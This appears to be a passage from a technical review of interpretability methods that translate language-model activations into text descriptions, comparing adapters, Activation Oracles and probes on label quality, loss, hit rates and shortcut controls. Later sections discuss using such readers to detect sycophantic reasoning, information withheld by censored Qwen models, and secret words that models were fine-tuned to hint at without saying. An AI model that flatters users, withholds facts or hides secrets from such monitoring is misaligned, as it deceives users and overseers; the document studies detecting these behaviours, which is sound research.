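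The last two rows of the table, the nearest-neighbour method and the untrained readout, rank in opposite orders on the two measures. The nearest-neighbour method finds the training feature with the most similar direction and copies its label. It beats the untrained readout by 18 points on agreement but loses by 2.7 on simulation. Copying helps on agreement because the copied label has the right style and, when labels repeat, may match the reference exactly. The untrained model has had no training on labels and words its descriptions differently, but they predict the feature's activity slightly better. It used the best of five injection scales, so some of its lead on simulation could be due to luck. The change in order still shows that a large gap in agreement need not mean a gap in accuracy.

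Li and colleagues also checked the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against a human annotator, who compared 100 pairs of descriptions and directly contradicted the judge's preference in only three. This supports using the judge to measure similarity to the label, but it doesn't test whether the label is right.

They then examined 100 descriptions from the trained reader to which the judge had given the lowest possible score, and assigned a cause to each:

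| Cause of the low score | Share |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous or incorrect label | 43.5% |
| Error by the reader | about 27% |
| Feature almost never active, so hard to describe | 18% |
| Error by the judge | 11% |

One feature is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its label, "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", is wrong. The reader correctly described the feature as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", but got no credit because the description didn't resemble the label.

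Li and colleagues sampled only the worst disagreements, where bad labels are most likely to show up, so the 43.5 per cent doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong overall. The sample also leaves out errors that the reader learned from its labels, because a description that repeated a wrong label would get a high score and so could never appear among the 100.

Low agreement is hard to interpret for the same reason. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with features of Gemma-2-9B, the best reader's agreement was 57, compared with 77 for Llama. We can't tell from the agreement scores whether the reader's descriptions were less accurate or the Gemma labels were worse.

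### Filtering the labels before training

Meng and colleagues tried to remove bad labels before training. For each feature, they gave a judge model, Qwen3-30B, the label and up to 12 of the texts where the feature was most active, with the most active token marked. The judge rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the pattern was and how specific the label was, then decided whether the label fitted each text. Labels that passed went through a stricter second round with up to eight texts. To be used in training, a label had to score at least 4 on both ratings and fit at least seven texts out of eight. For one kind of test set, they required a 5 on both ratings.

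They inspected 50 of the surviving pairs and found them generally sound. But the filter removed a great many labels. Layer 31, which they had checked by hand, has a dictionary of about 262,000 features, and the remaining labels were enough for a training set of 12,000 but not 24,000.

The filter probably catches labels like the one for feature 41101, since the judge rates vague descriptions low on specificity. It is less suited to catching some other shared errors. It uses only the texts that activate the feature most strongly, so a label can pass while missing the rest of the feature's range. It includes no texts on which the feature is inactive, so it can't directly test whether the label is too broad. It also considers one feature at a time, which allows many features to pass with the same label.

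The reader trained on filtered labels learned quickly. On 1,000 held-out features that met the training standard, its agreement with the labels rose from 1.6 per cent without training to 36.4 per cent after 1,500 examples and 52.3 per cent with 48,000. Agreement was 56.1 per cent on features that met the stricter standard. It was highest, at 80.5 per cent, on 200 features from the start of the SAE's list, where the SAE's training objective tends to put the most important ones. The filtering may have raised these figures, but Meng and colleagues did not report training a reader on unfiltered labels for comparison.

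The test sets were also filtered, which makes the references more trustworthy but the test less representative. Most of the 200 features in the hand check would not have passed the filter. A researcher who used the reader on a whole SAE would still get a fluent phrase for each of these features, but the agreement figures don't measure how accurate those phrases would be.

Even among the filtered features, the reader's description is sometimes more accurate than the reference label. One feature has the reference label "energetic social activities and atmospheres", while the reader generated "lively atmosphere". The feature is consistently most active on the word "lively", including in texts about debates and music, so the reader's description is more accurate. It still mentions atmosphere, which the feature doesn't require.

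Meng and colleagues warn that a description can agree with its reference and still be wrong, and that their reader may inherit errors from its labels. Because their judge is lenient, a description can also count as a match when it is less precise than the reference. Without a behavioural test of the same features, there is no way to tell how many of the 47.7 per cent that failed to match were the reader's errors, or how many of the matches repeated an error in the label.

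## Where the loss and the behavioural scores disagree

Training an adapter on reference labels greatly lowers its loss and usually improves its behavioural scores too. On Llama Scope features, for example, the scalar affine adapter that Pepper and colleagues trained has a far lower loss than the identity adapter, and its hit rate is 16 points higher than untrained readout's.

The loss and the behavioural scores can also agree about which trained adapter is best. On the Wikipedia topic vectors, the full-rank adapter has the lowest loss of any adapter tested, at 1.160, and a search using the best of its six descriptions ranks the right topic first 93.7 per cent of the time. The scalar affine adapter has a loss of 1.366, and the same kind of search ranks the right topic first 79.4 per cent of the time.

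The loss and the behavioural scores agree less closely among adapters trained on SAE labels. Their losses often differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 nats, and the adapter with the lower loss sometimes has the lower hit rate.

### The reversal on Gemma

The clearest disagreement is on an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma-2 models. The SAE has about 131,000 features, and Pepper and colleagues trained three kinds of adapter on its labels for Gemma-2-9B. In this table and below, "low-rank" means the scalar affine adapter with a low-rank term added.

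| Adapter | Validation loss | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank, r = 64 | 1.879 | 32.8% |
| Full-rank | 1.986 | 37.0% |
| Scalar affine | 2.008 | 38.9% |

The order by hit rate is the reverse of the order by loss. With only three adapters, that would happen one time in six if the two orders were unrelated, so the size of the gaps matters more than the reversal.

In other experiments by Pepper and colleagues, a hit rate averaged over 1,000 features has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.3 × √2, or 1.8 points. If the Gemma figures are about as precise, the 6.1-point gap between the low-rank and scalar affine adapters is more than three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.9-point gap between the full-rank and scalar affine adapters is about one standard error, too small to rank them, and their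 losses are also nearly equal.

Two other results support the larger gap. The first version of the paper, which didn't retest the selected descriptions, reports the same order, with hit rates of 36.7 per cent for the low-rank adapter, 40.5 for the full-rank one and 42.5 for the scalar affine one. The order is also the same when adapters of these three kinds, trained on Gemma Scope labels, describe Wikipedia topics. The right topic ranks in the top 100 for 14.7 per cent of topics with the low-rank adapter, 17.7 with the full-rank one and 46.5 with the scalar affine one.

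These standard errors don't cover variation between training runs. Pepper and colleagues list a single random seed in their training settings, so a second run might produce a somewhat better or worse low-rank adapter. Small differences between adapters are fragile, and one reversed between versions of the paper. For the 70B model, the scalar affine adapter led the low-rank one by 71.4 per cent to 68.3 in the first version, but the low-rank adapter led by 69.7 to 66.8 in the later version.

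The loss and the hit rate are also measured under different conditions. The loss is measured at the injection scale used in training, while the hit rate uses the best of six descriptions, each generated at a different scale. Selecting the best description favours adapters that succeed on different features at different scales. An adapter that correctly describes the same half of the features at every scale still has a hit rate of 50 per cent after selection. If another adapter is right only 30 per cent of the time at each scale, but its successes are independent across scales, at least one of its six descriptions is right for 1 − 0.7⁶ of the features, or 88 per cent. Real adapters will fall between these extremes. Part of the reversal on Gemma could therefore come from how much the descriptions vary across scales, and the low-rank adapter isn't necessarily worse at a single fixed scale.

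### Transfer to other vectors

On Llama Scope, the evidence from the adapter's own SAE is mixed. The low-rank adapter has a lower loss and a better detection score than the scalar affine one. Its hit rate is 1.5 points lower, but that gap is only a little larger than its standard error.

The split may arise because the labels and the detection test both come from texts that activate the feature, so an adapter that matches the labels more closely may describe those texts better. This explanation can't be general, because the 70B adapters show the opposite pattern, where the low-rank adapter has the higher hit rate but the lower detection score.

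The difference is much clearer when the same adapters describe features from the Goodfire SAE, whose labels they never trained on. The low-rank adapter has a hit rate of 42.1 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent for the scalar affine adapter. The hit rate doesn't depend on the style of the labels, so the ten-point gap means that the low-rank adapter's descriptions are worse.

The paper's first version has a fuller set of comparisons. Its hit rates are somewhat too high, but the gaps between adapters are large.

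| Trained on | Adapter | Loss on its own held-out data | Hit rate, Llama Scope | Hit rate, Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Low-rank | 1.619 | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Llama Scope | Scalar affine | 1.787 | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Wikipedia | Full-rank | 1.160 | 23.4% | 34.7% |
| Wikipedia | Scalar affine | 1.366 | 41.1% | 49.7% |
| Untrained | | | 31.3% | 40.4% |

The full-rank adapter trained on Wikipedia topics has the lowest loss on its own data, but it does worse than untrained readout on SAE features. The low-rank adapter has the same problem in the other direction. When it describes Wikipedia topics, the correct topic ranks in the top 100 in 13.4 per cent of cases, compared with 17.2 per cent for untrained readout and 44.6 per cent for the scalar affine adapter.

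The gradient helps to explain this. For the full matrix W, each training example contributes the gradient

∂L/∂W = g hᵀ,

where g is the gradient at the inserted vector. Take a direction v at right angles to every training vector. Then hᵀv is zero, so (g hᵀ)v is zero too. Under plain gradient descent, training never changes what W does to v. (The AdamW optimiser rescales each entry of the matrix separately, so this holds only roughly in practice.) W therefore learns how to treat the directions that topic vectors occupy and has little reason to treat other directions sensibly. The scalar affine adapter has one α for all directions, so whatever it learns about scaling topic vectors also applies to SAE features.

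The simpler adapter doesn't always have an advantage. On Gemma Scope features, the Wikipedia-trained scalar affine adapter had a hit rate of 19.7 per cent, about the same as the full-rank adapter's 19.1 and below the low-rank adapter's 28.9. All three were below the 31.4 per cent of untrained readout, so having fewer parameters evidently doesn't guarantee good transfer between kinds of vector.

Transfer between layers seems to be easier. Pepper and colleagues trained 32 scalar affine adapters, one for each layer of the 8B model, and then a single adapter on features from all layers together. The single adapter had a hit rate of 65.7 per cent, slightly above the 64.7 per cent for the separate ones, although its input did not include the layer number. They suggest that directions may keep much of their meaning from layer to layer, or that the bias may produce most of the adapter's effect by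 prompting the model to write a feature description whatever the layer.

### Overfitting and the dimension of the vectors

On Llama Scope, the full-rank adapter has a loss of 0.64 on training features and 1.743 on held-out features. These losses are equivalent to choosing between about two equally likely tokens on training features and nearly six on held-out features.

This overfitting starts before it shows up as a gap between training and validation loss. During the first pass through the data, every training example is as new to the adapter as a validation example, so the two losses stay close together. But at the end of that pass, the full-rank adapter already has a validation loss of 1.691, compared with 1.661 for the low-rank one. The low-rank adapter keeps improving until the end of the third pass, when its validation loss reaches 1.619. When Pepper and colleagues kept the examples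 in the same order on every pass instead of reshuffling them, the loss curves became smoother, but the full-rank adapter overfitted about as much.

They call this overfitting catastrophic. The gap of 1.1 nats is severe, but the final validation loss of 1.743 is still slightly lower than the scalar affine adapter's 1.787. The amount of data matters too. On a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 features, the scalar affine adapter has the lowest loss, at 1.960. Adding a low-rank term raises it to 1.976 at rank 4 and 2.156 at rank 256, and the full-rank adapter's loss is 2.327. Validation loss can detect this kind of overfitting because the held-out features come from the same SAE as the training features, but it can't show how badly an adapter will perform on vectors from elsewhere.

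The full-rank adapter doesn't overfit in this way on Wikipedia topics, and Pepper and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that each topic has about 17 descriptions, whereas each SAE feature has one label. The other is that the topic vectors vary in far fewer directions than the SAE's decoder vectors, which spread over nearly all 4,096 dimensions. About 200 directions account for more than 90 per cent of the topic vectors' variance.

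To separate the two, they first retrained the full-rank adapter with only one label per topic, the article's title. A gap appeared between training and validation loss, but the validation loss kept falling to the end of the run. They then gave each Goodfire feature six labels, the original and five paraphrases. The validation loss reached its minimum about 36 per cent of the way through the first pass and then rose. So changing the number of labels did not reverse the result for either dataset.

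That leaves the number of dimensions as their leading explanation, and a rough parameter count supports it. If the topic vectors occupied exactly 200 dimensions, only the part of W that acts on those dimensions would matter. That part has 4,096 × 200, or about 819,000, parameters, which is about 18 for each of the 44,673 training topics. For the Goodfire features, all 16.8 million parameters can matter, or about 410 per training feature. With 410 parameters per feature, the adapter can come much closer to learning a separate correction for each vector.

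The experiments are stronger evidence against the label-count explanation than for the dimension explanation. Paraphrases of one label repeat its errors, so six of them provide less information than six independent descriptions, although the experiment with single titles avoids this problem. The two datasets also differ in other ways. Topic vectors come from real activations and their labels are mostly correct, while SAE labels are often wrong, and an adapter with enough parameters can memorise wrong labels. Training on SAE features projected into 200 dimensions would test the dimension explanation more directly.

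### The best scale for each measure

Pepper and colleagues say that the injection scale with the lowest cross-entropy often differs from the one with the highest generation score. They don't publish losses at different scales, so the evidence for this is indirect, but there is good reason to expect it.

At injection scale s, the scalar affine adapter computes

f(sh) = αsh + b.

Only the product αs matters. Training keeps s at 1 and adjusts α, so it has already found the product that gives the lowest average loss, or at least a local minimum. In symbols, the slope of the loss with respect to s is

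∂L/∂s = α · ∂L/∂α at s = 1,

and ∂L/∂α is close to zero once training has converged. The average loss on the training labels should therefore be lowest near a scale of 1. The best scale for an individual feature can be different.

The hit rate seems to peak at a higher scale. The adapter trained on labels in capitals has no figure for a scale of 1, but interpolating linearly between the neighbouring points at 0.8 and 1.3 gives about 33 per cent, some 10 points below the peak at 2.1. The difference between the hit rates at 1.3 and 2.1 could be noise, but a 10-point difference is too large to be noise.

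The scales selected for the 70B model are consistent with this. Pepper and colleagues used a small calibration run to choose the best six neighbouring scales from a grid from 0.1 to 23.3. The chosen scales ran from 0.5 to 5.5 for the scalar affine adapter and from 0.8 to 8.9 for the low-rank one, with geometric midpoints of about 1.7 and 2.7.

Detection may favour lower scales than generation. Among the 20 features on which the two tests disagreed most, the median best scale for the scalar affine adapter was 0.8 for detection and 2.1 for generation. For the low-rank adapter, the medians were 2.1 for detection and 4.45 for generation.

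The mismatch probably comes from the bias, which has less influence at higher scales. The output then follows the labels' style less closely, which cross-entropy penalises at every affected token but the hit rate does not. A compromise chosen to lower cross-entropy will therefore give the bias more weight than a user would want.

This also changes which errors to expect at each end of the range. A trained adapter is vague at low scales, whereas Kharlapenko and colleagues found untrained readout vague at high ones. Following rules of thumb from untrained readout may therefore mean adjusting the scale in the wrong direction.

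Training makes the choice of scale less critical. The project page by Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) gives approximate counts for 3,243 Llama Scope features at six scales, where a description counts as accurate if at least one of ten texts written from it activates the feature. Training raises the number of features with accurate descriptions at all six scales from about 290 to 904. But about 1,320 features, or 41 per cent, still have accurate descriptions at only some scales. For those features, a fixed scale can fail even though the adapter can produce a good description at another scale.

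### Why equal losses can go with different descriptions

The loss depends on the probabilities an adapter assigns to the reference label, but a user typically reads only one description. Two adapters can assign the same probability to the label and still generate different descriptions.

In a hypothetical example, a feature for event-handling code has the label "event handlers". For the first word, two readers both give "event" a probability of 0.4 and "code" 0.6.

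| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "event" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "handlers" after "event" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average loss on the two words | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Most likely continuation after "code" | "that responds to events" | "snippets" |

With greedy decoding, reader A writes "code that responds to events" and reader B writes "code snippets". Their losses on this feature are identical because teacher forcing always supplies "event" as the first word, so the loss doesn't depend on what they would write after "code".

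Labels for other features may begin with "code", but these train the adapter to continue from that word for other vectors. A Wikipedia topic has about 17 descriptions with varied openings, so its loss covers more of the ways a description might begin. This may be one reason loss and retrieval agree so well on topics, besides both relying on reference text.

A related problem, exposure bias, is that teacher forcing never trains the reader to continue from its own mistakes. The risk grows with the length of the description. If each generated token had a 5 per cent chance of making the description diverge from anything in the training labels, a five-token description would avoid this 77 per cent of the time, and a 20-token description only 36 per cent of the time. Once a description has diverged, the training loss no longer directly indicates how good the next prediction will be.

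Researchers already knew this problem from earlier neural networks that generated text. In 2015, *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samy Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, proposed sometimes giving a model its own previous word during training instead of the correct one. They tested the method on image captioning, where, as in activation readout, a network turns a list of numbers into a short description. In the same year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues used the term exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They also argued that word-by-word training optimises something other than the score used to judge the finished text, and they trained models on that score directly.

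Exposure bias is probably a smaller problem for an adapter than it was for those networks. The frozen model was trained extensively on ordinary text and can continue almost any sensible beginning. The inserted vector also stays in the prompt, so the model can still use it after a poor first word. SAE labels are short, so errors have little room to build up. The longer Wikipedia descriptions should suffer more, yet the loss and the behavioural ranking agree best on them. Exposure bias is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the reversals on SAE features. Differences in how adapters treat unfamiliar vectors, and the selection over six scales, seem more important.

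There is some evidence that a reader loses information when it turns an activation into text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares a reader's explanations with the output of a probe, a small classifier trained on the same activations from Pythia-160M. When the probe recovered the same share of the words in the context as the reader did, about 80 per cent of the words it picked were actually in the context, compared with 56 to 63 per cent for the reader. The paper attributes the shortfall to generation, because the probe shows that the activation holds the information. The reader learned from reconstructing activations, not from reference labels, so the size of the gap may not carry over to adapters.

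### Choosing checkpoints, adapters and scales

These results suggest using the validation loss to narrow down the adapters and a behavioural test to choose between those that remain. A loss that stays near the untrained value shows that training has failed, and a rising validation loss is a warning sign of overfitting. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 nats between two successfully trained adapters shouldn't decide which one to use.

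Loss and behavioural scores can also rank checkpoints differently (checkpoints are copies of a model saved at intervals during training). *AdaTutor* (2026) trains an AI tutor. Its checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, at step 120, led to 88.55 per cent accuracy on maths problems after five turns of tutoring. The checkpoint with the best tutoring results, at step 220, reached 91.92 per cent. The researchers chose it using the same validation conversations, so some of the 3.4-point gain could be luck.

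The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is sometimes the right choice. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares five ways of training AI agents. It plots loss curves for three of them, and in each the validation loss was lowest near step 600 and then rose. Three of the five models were most accurate at step 600, and the other two at step 1,396, near the end of training. Adapter files are small, so it would be sensible to save several checkpoints on both sides of the minimum and test them all.

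A behavioural test needs enough examples to be more informative than the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training AI agents, gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for a test of 36 questions and 4.4 for one of 500. Two of the best scores it reports, 66.7 and 41.7 per cent, fell to 55.6 and 35.0 on a larger test.

For hit rates, the required number of features follows from the standard error of 1.3 points for 1,000 features. This implies that the hit rates of individual features have a standard deviation of about 41 points. To make a difference of D points between two adapters equal to two standard errors, a researcher needs roughly

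n = 8 × 41² / D²

features per adapter. That is about 130 for a difference of 10 points, 370 for 6 points and 3,400 for 2 points. Testing both adapters on the same features usually reduces these numbers, since a feature that is hard to describe tends to be hard for both.

Behavioural scoring takes little compute for a small model. Choosing the best of six descriptions and retesting it takes 70 short conversations per feature, or about 26,000 for 370 features. If each conversation has 50 tokens, generating them all for the 8B model takes about 15 minutes at the speed Pepper and colleagues measured on one A100. Saving compute is therefore not a good reason to choose a finished 8B adapter by its loss alone.

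Researchers may even be able to run the comparison early in training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends first building an evaluation that a good reader should be able to pass but that is hard for a model that sees only the text, then looking for training tasks that improve the results. In its experiments with fine-tuned readers, most of the improvement came in the first 10 per cent of training. The loss of the low-rank adapter on Llama Scope kept improving for three passes, though, so an early test is better for rejecting poor options than for separating close ones.

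The test should match how the researcher will use the adapter. Someone labelling one SAE can test on held-out features from that SAE, using detection scoring if the labels are for finding texts and generation scoring if they are for producing examples. Someone who expects to read vectors from other sources should include some of those vectors in the test, because the full-rank adapter had excellent results on Wikipedia topics but failed on SAE features. If no such test is possible, the scalar affine adapter is a reasonable default for Llama models, but a less safe one for Gemma, given the results there. Any final score should come from features that were not used to choose the checkpoint or adapter.

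The scale must be chosen separately. For an SAE feature, the researcher can choose among several scales by hit rate. For a topic vector or an ordinary activation, a more practical option is to calibrate one scale, or a small range, on similar vectors whose meaning is known.

Choosing the most coherent output is less reliable. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this for a version of Patchscopes that produces lists of tokens, using a language model to pick the scale whose tokens fit together best. Coherence is informative there because bad scales often produce a jumble of common words and symbols. But a trained adapter tends to write a coherent description even when the scale is so low that most of the description comes from the bias. Agreement between neighbouring scales can mislead for the same reason. At scales of 0.5 and 0.8, the adapter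 trained on capitals described feature 41101 as an assistant explaining something. It mentioned event handling only at 1.3.

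## Whether a fluent description comes from the activation or from a guess

A reader can write a correct description without getting it from the activation. Cross-entropy doesn't penalise this, because it rewards the reader for making the reference text probable by any means. The problem is greatest for readers that answer open-ended questions, since the wording of the question and the reader's own knowledge can both help it guess the answer.

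### How a reader can do well without interpreting the activation

An adapter can sometimes guess a plausible answer from the question alone. If the question is what a model is uncertain about while solving a maths problem, "its calculations" is a safe reply whatever the activation contains. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that an Activation Oracle for Qwen3-32B often gave this reply. A judge model rated 49.4 per cent of the oracle's responses as vague or generic.

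When the reader is given a question Q, the mutual-information bound becomes conditional on Q. The vector h can lower the loss by at most I(Y; h | Q), the information it adds about the answer Y once the question is known. If the question almost determines the answer, even a perfect reader gains very little from the vector.

A dominant answer in the training data has a similar effect. If 90 per cent of the yes-or-no answers are "no", a reader that ignores the vector and always gives "no" a probability of 0.9 is right nine times out of ten. Its loss is 0.33 nats, less than half that of a coin toss.

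*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. In a test of whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, meaning that it favoured what the user wanted to hear, the original oracle was right only half the time. But the difference between its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The oracle had extracted useful information from the activations, but its tendency to answer "No" hid it.

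The paper suggests that this default largely explains why Jakkli and colleagues found oracles close to chance at detecting sycophancy. But Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUCs, the highest being 0.60, so the explanation holds only if they calculated those AUCs from the written answers and not from the probabilities.

Cross-entropy training also favours guessing when the activation doesn't contain the answer. If every reference answer is specific, a reader gets the lowest loss by reproducing the usual distribution of those answers, never by writing that it can't tell. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether the model was about to produce a number. The oracle named 10 for all four arithmetic problems they list, whose answers were −8,369, 138, 909 and 2,408.

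Text inversion is a shortcut that still uses the activation. An activation holds a lot of information about the nearby text, so an adapter can reconstruct that text and answer from it. For example, if a model has just written about modular arithmetic, the adapter may report that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. This could be true, but a researcher could have made the same guess by reading the text. Activation Oracles are trained heavily on this kind of task, since about 600,000 of their million training examples involve predicting the words before or after an activation.

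### How much room each reader has for shortcuts

Pepper and colleagues argue that a scalar affine adapter, with only a few thousand parameters, has less capacity for shortcuts than a fine-tuned model with millions.

The adapter can still learn a dominant answer through its bias, as its outputs for a zero vector show. It can't learn to exploit differences between questions, because its prompt never changes. It also can't learn a new way to reconstruct text, because α scales every direction equally.

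A small adapter limits the shortcuts that training can add, but it leaves in place any that the frozen model may already have. When Pepper and colleagues used an adapter trained on SAE labels to read ordinary activations, many descriptions just named or described the current input token, even in fairly late layers. They think this is because many SAE features stand for particular tokens. The frozen model can also add facts it learned in its original training, as it may have done with Princess Diana's dates.

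A fine-tuned reader could learn any of these shortcuts, so its training questions matter more. *Building Better Activation Oracles* suggests that the answers to many LatentQA questions are hard to retrieve from the activations, which may reward guessing. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the chance-adjusted score on the paper's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change to the training.

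### What each control rules out

No single control covers all of these shortcuts.

| Control | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No activation, or a zero vector | answers from the question, the bias or the reader's own knowledge | text inversion |
| An activation from a different input | descriptions that would fit almost any input | text inversion |
| A reader given only the input text | questions that the text is enough to answer | which source the reader used, if both would work |
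| The same text with a different hidden state | both guessing and text inversion | failure on less clear-cut hidden states |

Shuffling activations can't detect text inversion because information about the input text moves with the activation. If a researcher replaces an activation from a passage about rivers with one from a passage about tax, an adapter that only reconstructs the input text will change its answer from rivers to tax. It will look well grounded because its answer does depend on the activation, but it uses only the activation's information about the input text.

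A zero vector works for adapters but not for Activation Oracles. The Oracles' injection formula divides the vector by its length, which is impossible when the length is zero, so the researcher has to leave out the injection instead.

Jakkli and colleagues tested oracles with and without activations from Qwen models, which give false answers about or refuse to discuss some topics that are politically sensitive in China. They hoped an oracle would reveal the information the model withheld, but its answers were as good or better without activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already had the facts, and fine-tuning seems to have made it more likely to state them. A correct answer about a censored event was therefore no evidence that the oracle had read it from the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of the study,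 recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations and tasks that text inversion can't solve.

### When the text is enough

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests whether readers provide privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not from prompting it. The paper uses factual questions from earlier studies of readers, such as which currency a country uses. It compares Patchscopes and a reader trained on LatentQA with the same language model given only the text and the question.

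| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA reader | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

Neither reader beat the text-only model on average, so success on these questions isn't evidence of privileged information. The result doesn't prove that the readers used text inversion, since a country's activation may well contain its currency.

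A second experiment shows that text inversion would be enough to reach the same accuracy. The researchers trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from Llama's layer 15 activations. They then gave the reconstructed text, which was sometimes wrong, to an ordinary copy of Llama along with the question. Its accuracy also averaged 64 per cent.

On harder questions, the preceding text explains only some of the oracle's correct answers. Jakkli and colleagues looked at about 2,300 points where Qwen3-32B was about to stop and reconsider its reasoning, choosing cases where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason in about 230 of them. A language model could also find the reason from the preceding text in more than half of those 230, which left about 100 cases, or 4 per cent of the total, where only the oracle found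 it.

They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model would reconsider for a different reason, without changing the tokens that the oracle read. The oracle gave the new reason in eight cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. It kept its old answer in five cases and gave a wrong new one in the other two. Fifteen cases are weak evidence, but the results fit text inversion well.

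### The same text with a different hidden state

A researcher can rule out text inversion by keeping the text the same and changing what the model has learned. The privileged-information paper does this by training models on the favourite foods, sports and other attributes of invented people. The reader, which has not seen these facts, must then answer from the modified model's activations.

The LatentQA reader identified a person's country 72 per cent of the time when the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with each name, and 3 per cent of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. With invented names and attributes, it scored zero on all six attributes. So most of its apparent success came from associations it already had with the names.

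In the reverse experiment, the researchers taught the facts about invented people to the reader but not to the model it was reading. A reader that relied on the activations should have been unable to recover these facts, but the LatentQA reader's accuracy averaged 27 per cent across the six attributes. When both models had learned the facts, the average was 24 per cent. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in that second test, so lucky guesses account for some of the score. Even so, the reader did no better when the activations came from a model that had learned the facts.

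Karvonen and colleagues had more success with a similar dataset. Their oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time on the invented people's attributes, compared with about 5 per cent for the untrained models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The low scores may be partly due to the models being read, which could answer open-ended questions about the people but scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

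The clearest positive result is in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues trained three copies of each of four language models to give hints about a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They then ran the same prompts through the copies and read the activations with natural language autoencoders, which learn from reconstructing activations instead of from reference labels. The descriptions named the copy's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. None of the words appeared in the prompts, so text inversion can't explain the difference.

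Jakkli and colleagues held the text constant in a different way and got a negative result. They gave Qwen3-32B logic and maths problems with or without a key piece of information. At 54 points, they inserted the same neutral words into its reasoning about both versions and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

| Problem | Words at the tested point | Oracle reports missing information |
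|---|---|---|
| Complete | the model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | copied from the complete version | 57% |
| Incomplete | the model's own | 78% |

The oracle gave the same verdict for the first two rows in 53 of the 54 cases, although the model was missing information in only one of those rows. Its verdict seems to have depended on the words rather than the model's state.

However, the test doesn't show that the activations at those words contained the missing information. If they didn't, no reader could have passed. Training a probe on the same activations would help settle this.

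The two results are compatible. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may change its activations similarly at many positions, which would make the secret easier to read than a passing confusion about one problem. Jakkli and colleagues also found that an oracle could detect a "pirate" vector added to a model's activations even when it was too weak to show in the model's text. Oracles can evidently detect some hidden states, but tests on models with implanted secrets may overstate how well they would do on ordinary models.

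### The two-hop test

Pepper and colleagues tested whether adapters can reveal an intermediate step that does not appear in a model's output. One of their prompts is "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". The model answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato, the bridge entity that links the book to the city.

They kept only the prompts from the TwoHopFact dataset for which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could name the bridge entity when asked directly and answer the full question immediately. This left 5,546 prompts, 12 per cent of the dataset, from which they sampled 500. For each sampled prompt, they generated ten descriptions at every combination of 32 layers and 20 token positions. A prompt counted as a success if any of its descriptions contained the bridge entity's name or an alias.

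| Reader | Bridge entity found |
|---|---|
| Scalar affine adapter trained on Wikipedia topics | 91.0% |
| Scalar affine adapter trained on SAE labels | 66.4% |
| Untrained | 56.4% |

Each prompt had 32 × 20 × 10 = 6,400 chances to succeed. If each description independently had probability p of naming the entity, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴⁰⁰.

| Chance per description | At least one success in 200 (one layer) | At least one success in 6,400 |
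|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 47% |
| 0.04% | 8% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 87% | 100% |

A reader could thus score over 90 per cent by naming the entity about once in 2,500 descriptions. Real descriptions are not independent, and success rates vary a lot between prompts, layers and positions. But the calculation shows that a score of 91 per cent implies little about any one description.

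Pepper and colleagues also report how often individual descriptions named the entity, for the 280 prompts where both the topic-trained adapter and the untrained reader found it at least once. The adapter named it in 4.26 per cent of descriptions, or about 273 of the 6,400 per prompt, and the untrained reader in 0.38 per cent, or about 24. Both averages are far more than one lucky hit per prompt. They include early layers and positions where the model may not have identified the entity yet, so the rate at the best positions must be higher.

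Pooling raises both readers' scores but makes the difference between them look smaller. With pooling, the topic-trained adapter found the entity in 1.6 times as many prompts as the untrained reader, but per description it named the entity 11 times as often. The per-description rate improved much less with the adapter trained on SAE labels, from 0.43 to 0.71 per cent. That adapter also missed the entity in 40 prompts where the untrained reader had found it, while the topic-trained adapter missed it in only two such prompts.

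With descriptions from only its best layer, the topic-trained adapter found the entity in 73.0 per cent of prompts. The best of 32 linear probes, one trained for each layer, found it in 67.0 per cent. Pooling raised the probes' score to 85.6 per cent, a gain about as large as the adapter's. A researcher who didn't already know the answer would have a harder task than either score suggests, because nothing marks the few descriptions that contain it.

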